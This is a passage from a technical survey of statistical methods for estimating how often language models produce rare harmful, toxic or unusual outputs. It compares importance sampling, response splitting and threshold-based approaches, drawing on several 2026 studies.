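The proposal yields the second kind of response once in 100,000 draws. About 99.5% of runs of 500 draws contain none, and their estimates are close to 0.00008, with an apparent standard error of 0.0000036. Nearly all the remaining runs contain exactly one, which adds 2/500, or 0.004, and brings the estimate to about 0.0041, 41 times the true probability. The average over all runs is exactly the true probability, though hardly any single run gives that value. The true standard error is 0.00028, about 80 times the apparent one.

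The diagnostics from earlier sections don't detect the missing responses. In a typical run, all the harmful responses have the same tiny weight, so no large weight stands out among them. The effective sample size is about half the sample size. The missing responses lower the expected mean weight by only 0.00002, far less than its standard error of 0.045. The mean weight could reveal the missing legal prompts in the running example because they made up 30% of the target. Here the missing responses account for a fifth of the harm but only one in 50,000 of the model's responses.

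More draws would correct the estimate. A run of a million draws would contain about ten responses of the second kind and give a standard error of about 6% of the true probability. Truncation would prevent this correction. An evaluator who knew that harmful responses normally have a weight of 0.00016 might regard a weight of 2 as an outlier and set a ceiling of 0.01. The expected estimate would then be 0.0000801 however many draws the evaluator made, and runs containing responses of the second kind would look like all the others.

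Mixing the proposal with the original model doesn't solve the problem either. If each model wrote half of the responses, no weight would exceed 2, but the second kind would appear only about once in 67,000 draws, so almost every run of 500 would still contain no examples of it. To find the second kind with few draws, the evaluator would need a proposal that produces it more often, such as one built from different examples of harm.

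Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, found a similar omission in real data. They estimated how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text, then reused the same samples with a wider definition of toxic. The table shows the estimates per 100,000 stories for two proposal methods, that of Angell and colleagues and the older twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer each token towards the event.

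| Definition of toxic | Direct sampling | Angell's method | Twisted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Slightly wider | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Wider | 12.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Widest | 28.9 | 12.1 | 11.3 |

Both methods were accurate for the event they were designed for, but missed about 60% of the widest event. The stories added by widening the event were possible under the original model but too rare under the proposals. A safety team that revises its definition of harm should therefore build a new proposal instead of rescoring old samples.

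### Testing proposals against known probabilities

Several groups have since proposed other ways of estimating rare outcomes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling with a fixed prompt. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built *PosteriorBench*, a test with reliable reference values. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B and searched them for simple features such as a swear word or a Chinese character. From these features they chose 21 tasks with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in ten.

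By the rare-event version of Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem, the number of draws needed is roughly

exp(D) / h,

where h is the share of the proposal's responses that show the behaviour, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's responses with that behaviour and the proposal's. Xun and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 960 draws. They had 4,968 proposals that showed the behaviour in at least a tenth of their responses. By this formula, 1,394 of them needed fewer than 960 draws, and their median estimate was only 7% too low. The others mostly gave underestimates, which grew larger as the required number of draws increased.

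The formula is a guide to the order of magnitude and can miss smaller omissions. In the example with two kinds of harm, it gives about 11 draws because an estimate that leaves out a fifth of the harm still counts as close by this standard.

The proposals that needed less compute often gave estimates that were far off. The best ones based on written instructions had average errors of a factor of between 20 and 90. An adaptation of Angell and colleagues' proposal reached the required share of a tenth on 12 of the 21 tasks and never on the other nine. Its success depended more on the type of behaviour than on how rare the behaviour was. Blending a proposal with the original model, as Angell's team had done, made the proposal more faithful for every kind the researchers tried this on.

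The most accurate proposal was a model trained on real examples of the behaviour. Its average error was about a factor of four, but building it took about four million runs of the model per task, most of them direct draws to find the examples. In the median task, these draws already produced about 1,200 examples, enough to estimate the probability directly to within about 3%. Such a proposal may be useful for studying what the behaviour looks like, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

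### Splitting promising responses

Liu and colleagues propose generating many responses at once with the original model, which avoids the need for a separate proposal distribution. The method pauses at intervals to copy the promising responses and drop some of the others. The weights record how much probability each unfinished response represents.

Suppose there are 100 unfinished responses with a weight of 0.01 each, and four of them look likely to become toxic. The method might replace these four with 50 copies drawn at random from them, and keep 50 of the other 96. The four had a total weight of 0.04, so each copy gets 0.0008. The 50 kept responses split the remaining 0.96, so each gets 0.0192. If ten of the copies become toxic and none of the other responses do, the estimated probability is 10 × 0.0008, or 0.8%.

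The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the responses, because each group keeps its total weight, but the variance depends on the grouping. Liu and colleagues grouped later text by a toxicity score and early text by the model's internal activity, because a toxicity score is not very informative near the start of a story. For one prompt, they compared the methods over repeated runs of 14,336 responses each, using a reference value of 1.24 in 100,000 from direct sampling of about a million responses.

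| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting, best variant | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Splitting by toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Angell's method | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Twisted method | 1.37 | 4.31 |

Direct sampling with the same number of responses would have a standard deviation of 2.9. The best variant was therefore about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many responses, while the other three methods in the table were less precise than direct sampling. A single run of any of the four methods was unreliable. The methods can't be ranked by their average estimates, because the reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories and has a standard error of 28%.

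Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per run. Their method's average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference values, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell's. But in two of the three categories reported for this model, harm occurred in 2.6% and 3.8% of direct samples, so it was not rare. In those categories, the version of Angell's proposal they used produced harm in 2.3% and 1.9% of responses, less often than the original model. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how Angell's method performs with a proposal that works as intended.

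An advantage of splitting is that its estimates remain unbiased when the definition of the event changes, because all the text comes from the original model. In the test with three wider definitions of toxicity, estimates from the variants that used internal activity stayed within about 3% of direct sampling for each definition. These variants can still miss a kind of harm that nothing in the early text predicts, because they make few copies of the responses that lead to it.

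### Rare inputs

The methods so far estimate how often the response to a fixed prompt is harmful, while others estimate how often a prompt from some distribution triggers a particular behaviour. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied small models that always output their most probable next token. They estimated how often a random input leads to a given token, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that led to the token and returned an estimate of zero.

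An alternative method divides the rare event into stages. If there are six successive thresholds, and 10% of the cases that reach each one pass it, the final event has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but the evaluator only has to estimate probabilities of 10%. The method uses the model's internal activity instead of its input text. It requires fitting a distribution to that activity, and a poor fit biases the estimate.

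Parulekar and Liu also show that the choice of method depends on the cost of different mistakes. For a true probability q and an estimate p, one common score is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of zero scores infinity, where lower is better. The proposed alternative score stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse an underestimate is. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the proposed method beat the strongest existing one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the existing method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

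In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a similar series of thresholds but need only the model's responses. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessively long answers, and also tested the open-weight models for endless repetition. An estimate could take as few as 200 responses. The method creates an artificial distribution of prompts by using another language model to turn random numbers into tokens. Changing this second model changes the prompts and can change the estimated probability considerably. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect in deployment. To estimate those rates, an evaluator would also need to know how the artificial prompts differ from the ones users write.
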